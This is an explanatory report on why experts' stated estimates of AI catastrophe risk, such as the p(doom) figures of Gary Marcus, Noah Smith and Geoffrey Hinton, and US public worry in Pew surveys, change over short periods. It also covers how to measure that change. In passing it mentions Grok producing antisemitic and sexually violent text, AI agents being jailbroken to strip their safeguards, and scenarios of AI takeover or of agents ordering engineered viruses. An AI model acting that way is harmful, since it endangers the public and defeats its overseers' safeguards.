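# Why experts' stated worry about AI risk changes over short periods, and how to measure the change

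## What a stated level of worry measures

Expert concern about artificial intelligence (AI) is how likely or how serious the people who work on or study AI say harm from it would be. They state it in surveys, interviews, essays and forecasting tournaments. The best-known form is p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. These statements can change a good deal within a few weeks. Sometimes the experts have learned something, but the answers can also change because a person was in a different mood, the question was different, or different people answered it.

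Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, described such a change in himself in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*. On a podcast in May 2025 he had argued that AI might well cause a catastrophe but that extinction was "vanishingly unlikely". By mid-July he put it at "maybe 3% now, much higher than a month ago". He attributed the rise to events at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On July 9 Musk presented a new model, Grok 4, and asked, as Fortune (2025) reported, "Will this be bad or good for humanity?" Musk said it would most likely be good, and that he would like to be alive to see it either way. Around the same time, Grok produced antisemitic and sexually violent text, and xAI struggled to stop it. Marcus had discounted extinction partly because he thought an AI was unlikely to be malicious. He now thought that a powerful and reckless person might launch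 a dangerous system by accident.

This looks like a change of belief, since Marcus learned new facts and explained how they affected his conclusion. The size of the change is harder to judge. "Vanishingly unlikely" could mean one chance in a thousand or one in a million. He also took that position while arguing against a host who thought doom likely, and people may state their side more strongly in an argument. He wrote that Musk's remarks had "really frightened" him, so he became frightened and reassessed the risk at the same time.

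In this report, a commentator is someone who, like Marcus, writes or speaks about AI to a general audience, with or without technical training in it. A practitioner builds, tests or sells AI systems, or runs a company that does. A researcher publishes on AI, its safety or its likely course. Many people hold more than one of these roles, and the role affects what a person risks by making a statement. A commentator can announce a new p(doom) and lose nothing, whereas an employee who says the same about an employer's product may lose their job.

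People state their worry about AI in forms that can't be converted into one another. Probabilities look the most exact. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, published a p(doom) of 3.38% and about a year later wrote *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why*. Another forum post, *My AI vibes are shifting*, expresses a feeling as a probability, reporting a fall "(vibewise)" from 5% to "like 1%". Other people choose a point on a scale. The polling firm YouGov asks working Americans twice a year how worried they are that their work could be automated, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) counts this series among the few that allow comparison over time. Others rank their fears. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, the economics columnist Noah Smith put AI-assisted bioterrorism first, ahead of sabotaged farm software and robots that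 exterminate humanity. A ranking doesn't show how strong each fear is, so all of Smith's fears could double without changing the order. Some surveys instead offer a choice between moods. Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation, asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel "more concerned than excited", "more excited than concerned" or equally both.

### Belief, feeling and statement

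A person's belief about AI is a credence, the probability they assign to a specified harm. They may also feel uneasy when thinking about it. Other people can record only what the person says, which may reflect the credence, the unease, or neither.

Health researchers have long asked about belief and feeling separately. *Predictors of perceived risk in first-degree relatives of patients with rheumatoid arthritis* used four separate items to measure how likely the relatives thought they were to develop the disease, how likely they thought this was compared with similar people, whether they felt at risk, and whether they were worried. The OECD (2025) guidelines on well-being make a similar distinction between a reflective assessment of one's life and an emotional state at a particular moment. A question such as "how worried are you about AI?" combines all of these in a single answer.

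The distinction between worry and credence matters because the two do not always move together. In *What's the Risk?*, a study of fear and risk estimates, people who worried a lot and people who worried little gave practically the same estimates of their chance of meeting a spider or a snake. Their estimates differed only for everyday fear triggers, and only modestly. *Risk perceptions of COVID-19 in Beijing* found that people who thought infection more probable worried slightly less, after accounting for their other perceptions (a coefficient of −0.05). The perceived impact of the epidemic on individuals was much more strongly linked to worry (0.47). If worry about AI behaves similarly, a researcher could grow more worried because the stakes seem larger, even if their estimate of the odds has not changed.

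However, there is also evidence that feelings can affect estimates of risk. *Worry, Risk Perception, and Controllability Predict Intentions Toward COVID-19 Preventive Behaviors* reviews studies in which frightened people judged risks to be higher, even when their fear was unrelated to the risk they were judging. None of this work concerns AI or experts, and it supports only the limited conclusion that worry is a poor proxy for credence but not independent of it.

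### The parts of an observed change

When a stated level of worry differs between two dates, the difference can come from six places:

observed change = change of belief + change of mood or salience + change in use of the scale + change in the question + change in who answers + random error

Salience is how readily a matter comes to mind at the moment of answering. An example of each part, in the same order:

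- Marcus raised his estimate because events at xAI suggested a route to disaster that he had thought remote.
- Readers asked Smith why his tone had turned pessimistic, and the simple answer, he wrote, was "I was in a worse mood": his rabbit was ill.
- A patient rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, then suffers a renal colic, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3, in an example from Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*.
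- In 2021 Pew's question spoke of "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they do; later versions dropped the explanation.
- Half of a group puts the risk at 5% and half at 15%, for an average of 10%; if four fifths of next year's replies come from the more worried half, the average is 13% and nobody has changed their mind.
- Survey respondents who rated their satisfaction with life twice within an hour gave answers that correlated at only .62, as Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, reports.

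The equation is a bookkeeping device, and its terms can overlap, as when fear raises an estimate. Some terms can be zero. When Marcus compares his own answers from May and July, the respondent is the same, so the fifth term is zero. A change in willingness to speak has no term of its own because it works through two others. It can change the mix of respondents, as when people who used to keep silent begin to reply, or how respondents use the scale, as when people who always replied stop softening their answers.

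A change in how someone uses the scale is the easiest of the six to overlook, because the number and the question both look the same as before. Psychologists call this response shift, and Vanier and colleagues define it as occurring when a change in the thing being measured does not fully explain the change in the score. They discuss three possible causes. A person's internal standard may move, as with the back pain. The parts of the concept may change in importance, so that someone who used to think of "AI risk" mostly as job losses now thinks first of engineered viruses. Or the concept may widen, as when "doom" comes to include a future in which people survive but have no say over it. Response shift is systematic, so a larger sample does not average it out as it does random error.

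Mood is easier to notice, but its effect may be smaller than Smith's remark suggests. Psychologists in the 1980s reported that a passing good or bad mood strongly affected how satisfied people said they were with their lives. According to Lucas, those studies had on average 11 participants per condition. Nine replications with samples five to ten times as large found an effect less than a tenth the size, about 0.15 of a standard deviation. Moods also cancel out across a group, unless some event worsens everyone's mood in the week of the survey. The order of questions can still affect answers. In Gallup's US polling, people who had just answered questions about politics rated their lives noticeably lower, and the effect disappeared when a neutral question about the respondent's own life came in between.

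### Validity, reliability and repeated surveys

Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. Retest reliability is how closely people's answers to the same question agree when they are asked again before anything relevant has changed. *Implementation outcome instruments for use in physical healthcare settings*, a review of health questionnaires, adds a third property, responsiveness, the ability to detect change.

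A measure can be reliable without being valid. *The COnsensus-based Standards for the selection of health Measurement INstruments (COSMIN)* (Mokkink, Prinsen and colleagues, 2016) uses classical test theory for its definitions. In that theory, every observation consists of a true score and an error, and the true score is the average answer a person would give over infinitely many repetitions. Someone whose answers would average 10% has a true score of 10%, even if 10% is a bad estimate of the danger or a poor reflection of what that person thinks.

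Single questions are moderately reliable. The correlation of .62 within an hour came from one study, and analyses of long-running surveys put the reliability of a single life-satisfaction question at roughly .67 to .75. Mokkink and colleagues mention .70 as a common threshold for a good instrument. People have lifelong experience of how satisfied they are, so answers about AI could well be less steady. Lucas defends single questions for simple matters but notes that they work less well for many-sided ones such as extraversion. Worry about AI seems many-sided too, since it may be about fraud, unemployment or extinction. There is no outside standard for checking the validity of a p(doom), and it may also be unclear what event and deadline the speaker had in mind.

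Repeated surveys come in two designs. A repeated cross-section puts the same questions to a new sample each time. It can track a population's average but not individuals, so a rise may mean that people changed their minds or that different people responded. A panel surveys the same people each time, which shows whose answers changed and in which direction. However, members drop out, and answering a question repeatedly can change how they understand it. Both designs need a fixed question. The OECD tells survey designers not to change the wording or response scale of its well-being questions.

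### Pew's series on concern and excitement

Pew's question about AI in daily life is a convenient example of a repeated series because it is short and has run since 2021. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results for all adults and by age, and *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives them by party. The table shows the percentage of each group who said they were more concerned than excited.

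| Group | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Ages 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Ages 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| Democrats and leaners | 31 | 31 | 46 | 46 | 51 | 56 |
| Republicans and leaners | 45 | 45 | 59 | 55 | 50 | 49 |

In the top row, concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023 and has stayed within two points of that level since. The margin of error in the June 2026 wave was plus or minus 1.8 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the jump, though it may be the only reason for the small changes afterwards. The change of wording doesn't explain the jump either, because it came between 2021 and 2022, when the figure hardly moved. A change in who answered also seems unlikely to explain it, since concern rose by between 13 and 16 points in both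 parties and every age group. Americans' general view of AI probably did shift. The release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, soon before the jump began, is an obvious candidate for the cause, but the question doesn't cover people's reasons, so the series alone can't confirm it.

The plateau is more deceptive, because someone who saw only the total would conclude that three years of news about AI had not changed opinion. The total was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, but over that period concern rose 13 points among adults under 30 and fell 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. It rose ten points among Democrats and fell ten points among Republicans. Among liberal Democrats it rose from 45% to 63%, and among conservative Republicans it fell 14 points, while moderates in both parties showed no significant change.

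Even the breakdown does not show who changed their mind. Some adults who were under 30 in 2023 had turned 30 by 2026, and younger people had joined the group. People also change parties. Pew draws its respondents from a standing pool, the American Trends Panel, but the published figures are percentages for each wave and do not track individuals, so readers have to treat them as a repeated cross-section.

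People's expectations about AI can change while their overall feeling about it barely does. On Pew's other question, about jobs, the share of adults who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, while the share more concerned than excited went from 51% to 52%. This is possible because the main question measures the balance between concern and excitement, so somebody who became both more worried and more excited could go on answering "equally" for years. Results can also differ with the wording of the question. Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control* reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, taken ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, in which 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast". The under-30s in that poll expressed more concern than people of 60 and over, whereas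 in Pew's June survey the oldest group was the most concerned, at 59%.

All these figures describe the US public, so they are not evidence of what AI researchers or practitioners think. Pew's question would be a poor way to find out, because it is about AI in daily life. A researcher could truthfully answer "more excited than concerned" and still put the chance of human extinction at 10%.

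## A columnist's change of tone: Noah Smith in 2026

The columnist Noah Smith has written about AI risk on his blog, Noahpinion, since early 2023, so readers can check his account of how his views changed against what he wrote at the time. This is unusual, because most people who say they have changed their mind about AI leave no record of what they thought before.

*LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (Smith, 2023) came out in March 2023, a little over three months after the release of ChatGPT. In it, Smith listed six ways humanity could die out quickly, including nuclear war, bioweapons and extermination by robots. He found no plausible way for a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to cause any of them. He argued that LLMs could only produce text, and only when somebody prompted them. If one gave terrorists instructions for making a weapon, it would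 be repeating published text that they could also find with a determined search. Smith accepted that a more general AI might kill everyone, but he said that no such AI existed and he wasn't sure one ever would.

On December 15, 2025, Smith wrote in *My thoughts on AI safety* (Smith, 2025) that he was "not very afraid" that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would destroy humanity. His argument, as he later summarised it, was that smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful, so a sufficiently advanced AI would probably see coexistence as a better long-term bet than genocide.

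Smith published the gloomy post 60 days later, on February 13, 2026. *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (Smith, 2026) begins with his rabbit accidentally biting his finger. A tiger would have killed him, he wrote, and with machines about to overtake human intelligence, people would spend the rest of their lives "sleeping next to a tiger". Readers asked what had changed his mind, and within days he replied with "Updated thoughts on AI risk".

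### A change of tone and a change of belief

In his reply, Smith distinguished the eventual replacement of humanity by something posthuman, such as godlike AIs, a hive mind or modified humans, from a catastrophe that kills people. His readers had confused the two. He said he had always expected the replacement, having grown up on science fiction about it, and that his bad mood had only made him describe it more glumly. But he was "a lot more worried" about a catastrophe than he had been three years earlier, for a reason unrelated to the rabbit.

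The reason was vibe-coding, in which a person describes the software they want and an AI writes it. In 2023, Smith had assumed that a program that handles language could only talk. He now saw that computer code is also a language, and that it is easier for a machine to learn because the machine can check whether the code works. He imagined a terrorist stripping the safeguards from a nearly state-of-the-art AI, then having it write a simulation that designs 100 lethal viruses and a program that hacks into virology laboratories to produce them.

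The 2023 post supports his account of this change. In it he quoted a scenario in which AIs steal money, order proteins from an unsuspecting laboratory and pay somebody to release the resulting germ, and he objected that LLMs could not do most of this. In 2026 he told Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and puts his own p(doom) at about 50%, that his main fear was an angry teenager telling his AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, to set up a shell company and order modified viruses from a laboratory. Many of the steps are the same in both scenarios, but Smith had come to believe that software could carry them out. The one who wants to kill was also now a human instead of the AI, and a bad mood would not produce such specific changes.

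His claim that he had always expected humanity's replacement is harder to confirm. It may well be true, since a hive mind or modified humans would count and neither requires AI. But in 2023 he doubted that general AI would ever exist, and by February 2026 he expected people to lose their place as the most intelligent beings within a couple of years, if they had not already. Somebody can believe throughout that humanity will be replaced eventually and still move the date from "perhaps never" to "soon". That change of belief could make a person gloomier regardless of their rabbit's health.

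Smith may be wrong about viruses. Belshaw's *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* quotes a rebuttal by Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses computationally and develops AI systems for protein design, and Smith admits that he is no expert in biology. But he told Shapira that he would lower his estimate if shown that such a virus will always be very hard to engineer, or that AI agents are very hard to jailbreak (strip of their safeguards). His ability to name facts that would change his mind is further evidence that he holds a belief and is not just expressing a mood.

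He also said that he worries less when AI agents disobey their instructions, because a disobedient agent might not carry out a murderous user's orders, and small failures give society a warning. Marcus, by contrast, raised his estimate after Grok misbehaved. If experts split this way, a survey taken after an incident could show almost no change in the average estimate even though many experts had revised theirs.

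### How Smith arrived at 10%

Smith's numbers are less convincing than his reasons, which he explained in an interview. Shapira gives the transcript in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*

On the podcast in December 2025, Smith put the risk of total extinction at 0.1%. When he returned after "Updated thoughts", the interviewer remembered that answer. Smith accepted a new figure of about 10% and agreed that it was ten times higher than before.

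However, the 0.1% was for extinction alone, while the 10% was for extinction or the collapse of civilisation. A change from 0.1% to 10% would be a hundredfold rise. The tenfold rise compares the 10% with the 1% that Smith now said he might have given for collapse in December. When Shapira suggested 5% for a collapse with no recovery, Smith declined to name a figure because he did not know whether survivors could rebuild.

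Smith also explained where the 10% came from. He questioned several AI models, whose estimates started at 1.5%, and "badgered" them with one consideration after another until the estimates stopped rising at about 10%. He then looked at a 2023 study of forecasters, whose answers clustered around zero and around 10%, and decided that people had better act as if the second group was right. This method is flawed because he pushed the models in only one direction, and reassuring considerations might have brought their estimates well below 1.5%.

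### A move in the other direction

Nathan Young's *My AI vibes are shifting*, the post that reported a fall from 5% to about 1%, was published on September 5, 2025. Young wrote it in about 30 minutes and described the numbers as a gut feeling, not a considered estimate. Of the eleven considerations he listed, five pointed to less risk, three pointed to more, and he was unsure about the other three. He ranked them only roughly by importance, and one reader replied that it was not clear why they added up to a fall of that size.

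Some of Smith's reasons are recent developments, such as AI revenue spreading across more companies and the public coming to dislike AI. But he also noted that people have often predicted the end of humanity and been wrong. That was just as true two years earlier, so it can explain a fall in his worry only if he had previously overlooked it or given it too little weight. His point about code is similar. Code was already a language in 2023, and he wrote that he should have seen the implication.

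Young described himself as "a bit less worried", although his estimate had fallen by four fifths. Smith's numbers, too, partly reflected his feelings. He told Shapira that the danger from a superintelligence "feels small", whereas he could easily imagine the engineered plague.

### What mood and question order can do

In 1983 the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed that people use their mood as information. They suggested that people asked how satisfied they are with their lives check their current mood instead of reviewing everything relevant. In one experiment, interviewers telephoned people on sunny and rainy days. Those called on rainy days reported being less satisfied with their lives, unless the interviewer had first drawn attention to the weather. Schwarz and Clore reasoned that people who noticed the cause of their mood stopped treating the mood as evidence about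 their lives. Smith made a similar correction when he blamed his gloomy post on the rabbit.

The weather result has not held up well. In 2013 Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless matched the life-satisfaction answers of more than a million Americans, collected over five years, to the weather on the day of each interview. Most weather conditions made no difference, and the few effects they found were very small. The general idea could still be right, because rain may do little to most people's moods and a sick pet may do more.

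In 1983, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky gave an early demonstration that unrelated feelings can raise people's estimates of risk. Their participants read a newspaper-style account of a death and then estimated how many people die each year from various causes. Their estimates rose even for causes unrelated to the story, and a sad story without a death had a similar effect. Smith's feelings about his rabbit could therefore have raised his estimate of the risk of a pandemic as well as making his prose gloomier, although he did not think they had affected the estimate.

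A more lasting like or dislike can have a similar influence. People judge how risky something is partly by how they feel about it, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. In 2000 Melissa Finucane and colleagues gave people information about technologies such as nuclear power. Participants who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risks, although they had read nothing about the risks. Emir Efendić and colleagues later repeated the experiment with larger samples and again found that judged risks and benefits moved in opposite directions, though telling people that the benefits were low did not raise the perceived risk. Similarly, a researcher who comes to distrust an AI company might rate its models as more dangerous without learning anything about the models.

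The order of questions can matter more than either. The economist Angus Deaton found an example in a study published in 2012, which used Gallup's daily interviews with about 1,000 Americans to follow the effects of the financial crisis. When Gallup asked political questions before asking people to rate their lives, the ratings fell far more than they had at the worst of the crisis. Anyone who missed the change in the questionnaire would have taken the drop as a sign of a national disaster.

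Some of the difference between Smith's answers may come from what he had just been discussing in each podcast interview, though there is no way to tell how much. Just before he accepted the figure of 10%, he had been talking about smallpox, the Black Death and a version of Covid that kills 90% of those infected. The December conversation had focused on whether a superintelligence would make itself harmless and whether people would still have well-paid jobs.

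### Whether one worry displaces another

Worry about AI might also change because of unrelated events. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which the psychologist Elke Weber applied to climate change, people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new threat reduces their concern about older ones. If that were true of AI, a war or a recession could make experts report less concern while their beliefs about its risks stayed the same.

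The Covid-19 pandemic provided a test. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that their concern about climate change had diminished. Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues found that people paid less attention to climate change during the pandemic, but those who worried more about Covid also tended to worry more about the climate. The limit seems to apply to attention, which is closer to salience than to worry. These studies covered the general public and a different threat, but Smith's case fits them. He added a new fear of engineered viruses to his old view of superintelligence, which he said had hardly changed.

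### Why remembered change is weak evidence

Smith's explanation of his gloom is plausible, but people are often wrong about what influenced them. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent picked the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining their own judgements often name whatever cause seems likely, much as an outsider would.

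The conclusion applies less strongly to a columnist who has written out his argument than to a shopper with no real reason to prefer one pair. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people are often right when the true cause is obvious. But when mood and beliefs change together, a person may be unable to tell which changed first. Richard Smith (2026), in *(Somewhat) More Optimistic*, wrote that he had been "depressed as hell" in December while working on a book about AI and human extinction, as each new piece of evidence looked more damning than the last. He resolved to lighten up over Christmas, and by March he was somewhat more hopeful. It is unclear whether the evidence depressed him or his depression made the evidence look worse.

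People can also misremember their earlier opinions. Michael Ross argued in 1989 that people infer what they used to think from what they think now, adjusting for how much they believe they have changed. If they assume their views are consistent, they remember too little change. In an experiment George Goethals and Richard Reckman published in 1973, a discussion shifted high-school students' views on busing for racial integration. The students then remembered their original views as close to their new ones.

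People who expect to have changed make the opposite mistake. Michael Conway and Ross studied students who took a study skills course that had no effect on their grades. Afterwards, the students remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, which made the course look useful. An author describing their own change of mind could make the same error. In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti (2026) describes going from general optimism about AI to extreme concern, and begins each section with what he used to believe. He wrote those descriptions after he had changed his mind, so it would be safer to check them against his older posts.

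On the podcast, Shapira asked Smith what figure he would have given a year earlier. Smith answered "probably about ten percent", which would have meant his estimate had not changed. He then explained that he meant the figure he would have reached a year earlier if someone had given him today's information. Without the recorded 0.1% and the follow-up question, a listener could easily have taken his answer as a report of what he used to think.

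Smith published his views on chatbots in 2023, so nobody has to rely on his memory of them, at least for the questions he answered at the time. The record is still a poor guide to how confident he was, since he gave no probability and said he was writing partly because "it's fun". It also cannot show why he changed his mind. His tenfold increase depends on a 1% estimate for a collapse of civilisation, which he supplied only afterwards.

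## One person, several probabilities: Geoffrey Hinton's estimates

Noah Smith gave no probability in 2023, so there is little to compare his later figures with. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has given several, and whether they show a rise, a fall or no change depends on which two are compared. Since leaving Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, he has put the risk at more than 50%, at 10% to 20%, and at about 10%.

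### What Hinton has said since 2023

Hinton's early warnings often did not include a probability. In May 2023 he told Reuters that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change (Fortune, 2023). By the end of 2024, journalists were citing 10% as his earlier estimate.

Hinton explained how he arrives at his figures in a question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, which put the video online on June 27, 2024. He said he actually thought the existential threat was more than 50%, but didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. Taking account of the opinions of everybody he knew, he settled on "sort of 10 to 20%". Earlier that month, BNN Bloomberg (2024) had reported him giving a 50-50 chance that AI would outsmart humanity, which is an estimate of how capable machines will become, not of what they will do to people.

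On December 26, 2024, Sajid Javid, a former British chancellor who was guest-editing a BBC radio programme, asked Hinton whether anything had changed since he gave odds of one in ten. "Not really, 10% to 20%," Hinton replied. When Javid remarked that the estimate was going up, Hinton answered, "If anything." *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (Currier, 2024) reproduces part of the Guardian's report, which described the event as human extinction within three decades. In April 2025 Hinton said he agreed with Elon Musk that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance that AIs "will take over", and according to TechSpot he called this "just a wild guess".

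The BBC interviewed him again on September 9, 2026, for its programme Newsnight. Victoria Derbyshire asked if he put the chance of AI killing everyone, perhaps within ten years, above 10%. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he said it would be "very foolish" to put the risk as low as 1%. He said, "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," but added that nobody really knew how to give a sensible one. The 10% figure came from a prediction by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, which Derbyshire was asking about, according to the programme's post included in NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*.

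Later that month he put the probability of "catastrophic harm" at 10–20% and called it a gut feeling, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. In October, Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026) cited 10–20% as his estimate for extinction in the coming decades.

| Date | Figure | Event | Deadline | Own view or adjusted for others' |
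|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | None | AI perhaps more urgent than climate change | None | Own |
| June 2024 | Over 50% | Existential threat | None reported | Own |
| June 2024 | 10–20% | Existential threat | None reported | Adjusted |
| December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | Three decades | Not stated |
| April 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes over | None reported | Not stated |
| September 9, 2026 | About 10% | AI kills all humans | One decade | Not stated; interviewer supplied the figure |
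| Late September 2026 | 10–20% | Catastrophic harm | None reported | Not stated |
| October 2026 | 10–20% | Human extinction | "Coming decades" | Not stated; cited by the press |

### Changes of mind and changes of question

The largest gap in the table is between more than 50% and 10–20%. Hinton gave both figures in the same answer, so the gap can't be a change of mind. The higher figure is what forecasters call an independent impression, the conclusion a person draws from the arguments alone. The lower one is an all-things-considered view, which also accounts for disagreement among other well-informed people. Both are reasonable to report, but different events would change them.

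A simple model shows how much the adjustment can hide. Suppose someone forms an adjusted view by taking a weighted average:

adjusted view = w × own view + (1 − w) × average view of others

If the person's own view is 50%, the others average 5%, and w, the weight on the person's own view, is one fifth, the adjusted view is 14%. If the person's own view then rises to 75%, the adjusted view rises only to 19%, so somebody who publishes "10 to 20%" would have no reason to change it. But if the colleagues' average rises from 5% to 15% while the person's own view stays at 50%, the adjusted view becomes 22%, which is above that range. The weights are invented, since Hinton has not said how he combines opinions, but the example shows that his published estimate could stay the same even if his private view changed a lot.

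There is little evidence that Hinton's estimate rose in December 2024. Macao News' *AI's 'godfather' thinks a catastrophe in next 30 years has become more likely* (2024) reported that he had "upped" his earlier 10%. But he had already said 10–20% in June, and when Javid asked whether anything had changed, he first answered that it hadn't, really. He then said "if anything", which could be a small concession that the risk was growing or a polite response to a joke.

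Estimates also differ because they refer to different events. An AI could take control of the world and keep people alive, and an engineered virus could kill everyone without any AI being in control. A person can therefore consistently give either takeover or extinction the higher probability. Catastrophic harm includes extinction, so its probability should be at least as high over the same period. Hinton's two answers in September 2026 fit this rule, and he need not have changed his mind between them.

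The best argument that Hinton's estimate really changed is that the period it covered shrank from three decades to one between December 2024 and September 2026, while the probability stayed at or near 10%. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over three decades would mean about 3.5% in the first decade, and a 20% chance would mean about 7%. The 2026 estimate is higher than either, so anyone who compares only the headline figures will miss a possible increase.

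However, the risk is unlikely to be the same every year. If most of the danger begins once AI surpasses people, expecting that moment sooner raises the risk for the next decade, even if superhuman AI seems no more dangerous than before. Hinton now expects it sooner. His estimate was once 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and is now perhaps 10 or fewer, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report on the Newsnight interview. The report treats these as estimates of when the catastrophe could happen, but when Hinton left Google in 2023, he gave the same "30 to 50 years" as his earlier estimate for smarter-than-human AI. In the spring of 2025, he said that artificial general intelligence, an AI with humanlike cognitive abilities, could arrive in ten years or less, Fortune reported.

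Still, Hinton may not have worked out a new figure for the decade. Derbyshire chose both the 10% and the period, and he said only that her figure was not unreasonable. He might have said the same of 5% or 20%. His remark about 1% is firmer because it rules something out.

The table also can't show what Hinton assumed people would do about the danger. He told the METR audience that humanity had a good chance of surviving but had better think very hard about how. Some people give a low p(doom) because they expect governments to slow AI development before it becomes too dangerous. If those governments announced that they would not intervene, these people should become more worried, even if the technology was developing exactly as they had expected. In *p(doom)*, Marcus quotes the researcher Katja Grace, who arrived at 19% after a long calculation and warned listeners that she might change the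 figure the next day. She also pointed out that people could alter some of the quantities in the calculation, for example by putting more effort into understanding what goes on inside AI systems.

Rounding hides smaller changes. Someone whose estimate doubles from 10% to 20% can keep saying "10 to 20%" throughout. Hinton told the Guardian that the point of giving numbers is to say that the risk is serious, and compared it to a bus that you wouldn't board if you heard it had a 10% chance of crashing. Since 10% and 15% make that point equally well, he has little reason to update the number when his opinion shifts.

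### Two ways to arrive at 10%

Even when two people agree on the event and the deadline, the same figure can rest on different beliefs. Suppose that catastrophe can come only from superintelligence. Its probability is then the product of two others:

P(catastrophe) = P(superintelligence by the deadline) × P(catastrophe if superintelligence arrives)

Ana thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence by the deadline and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. Ben puts these chances at 20% and 50%. Both report a p(doom) of 10%.

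Suppose a new AI system appears, and both judge that this is four times as likely in a world where superintelligence will arrive by the deadline as in one where it won't. Under Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds of arrival by four. Ana's odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%, and Ben's go from 1:4 to 1:1, or 50%. If the news doesn't change their views of how dangerous superintelligence would be, Ana's p(doom) rises to 16% and Ben's to 25%.

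Equally strong news about danger has the opposite effect. An experiment might suggest that advanced systems are harder to control than people had hoped, and so quadruple the estimated odds of catastrophe given superintelligence.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence by the deadline | 50% | 20% |
| Catastrophe if it arrives | 20% | 50% |
| p(doom) at first | 10% | 10% |
| p(doom) after the news about arrival | 16% | 25% |
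| p(doom) after the news about danger instead | 25% | 16% |

Ben and Ana both responded correctly, but an observer who knew only their totals might conclude that Ben had overreacted to the first piece of news and Ana to the second. Changes can also cancel out. If Ana becomes certain that superintelligence will arrive but halves her estimate of the danger, she still reports 10%.

Asking about each step separately can also show that an expert's estimates cover different periods. In 2024 Hinton put the chance that AI would surpass human intelligence within 20 years at about 50%. If only such an AI poses an existential threat, the risk over those 20 years cannot exceed 50%, even if disaster is certain once it arrives. His personal estimate of the risk, more than 50%, must therefore cover a longer period or include other dangers, unless he meant one of the numbers loosely.

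Aryeh Englander, whose doctoral research on estimating AI risk Marcus describes, recommends splitting the question this way because machine-learning researchers can then answer the questions about machine learning while economists answer the ones about economics. But he warns that it is often unclear how to divide the problem or recombine the answers, and that the list may leave out an important route to disaster. If the numbers being multiplied are made up, the result is too. Splitting the question still helps someone studying change, because a person who revises one step can say which one.

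### The argument over p(doom)

Many people who take AI risk seriously dislike the term p(doom). Isaac King argued in January 2024 that they should stop using it, mainly because people who exchange these numbers may not be talking about the same thing. One person might say 90%, meaning humanity will probably lose control of its future, and another might say 5%, meaning AI will probably not kill everyone. They could agree about both outcomes and still think they disagreed completely. King also thought the number was a poor way to persuade a general audience, because many people find explicit probabilities strange and opponents can easily call them made up.

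Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, would rather ask for the minimum policy that would prevent extinction than for a probability. In 2008 he advised against using a non-numerical procedure to produce what looks like a numerical probability. His question would reveal some changes well. A researcher who used to answer "independent audits" and now answers "a worldwide ban on training more capable models" has plainly changed position. But the answers are hard to average or rank, and several policies might be sufficient only in combination. A person's answer could also change because they had lost faith in governments, even if their view of AI stayed the same.

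A guest on Liron Shapira's podcast Doom Debates later called p(doom) a "dumb meme". He objected, among other things, that it is vague and fatalistic, and that it confuses people's independent impressions with estimates they have adjusted after hearing other people's. If everyone adjusts their estimate towards everyone else's before a survey averages the answers, the same opinions count more than once. He suggested asking people how they have updated, and gave the example of a pessimist who puts the odds of human extinction in his lifetime at 99:1, then lowers them to 9:1 after learning about a promising safety technique. The pessimist still sounds desperate because his probability has only fallen from 99% to 90%, but the evidence was strong enough to divide his odds by eleven.

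This is the most useful of the proposals for tracking change, because it involves asking experts about change directly. Its weakness is that people misremember what they used to believe, so they would need to describe the change soon after it happened, or someone would have to compare their account with an estimate recorded beforehand.

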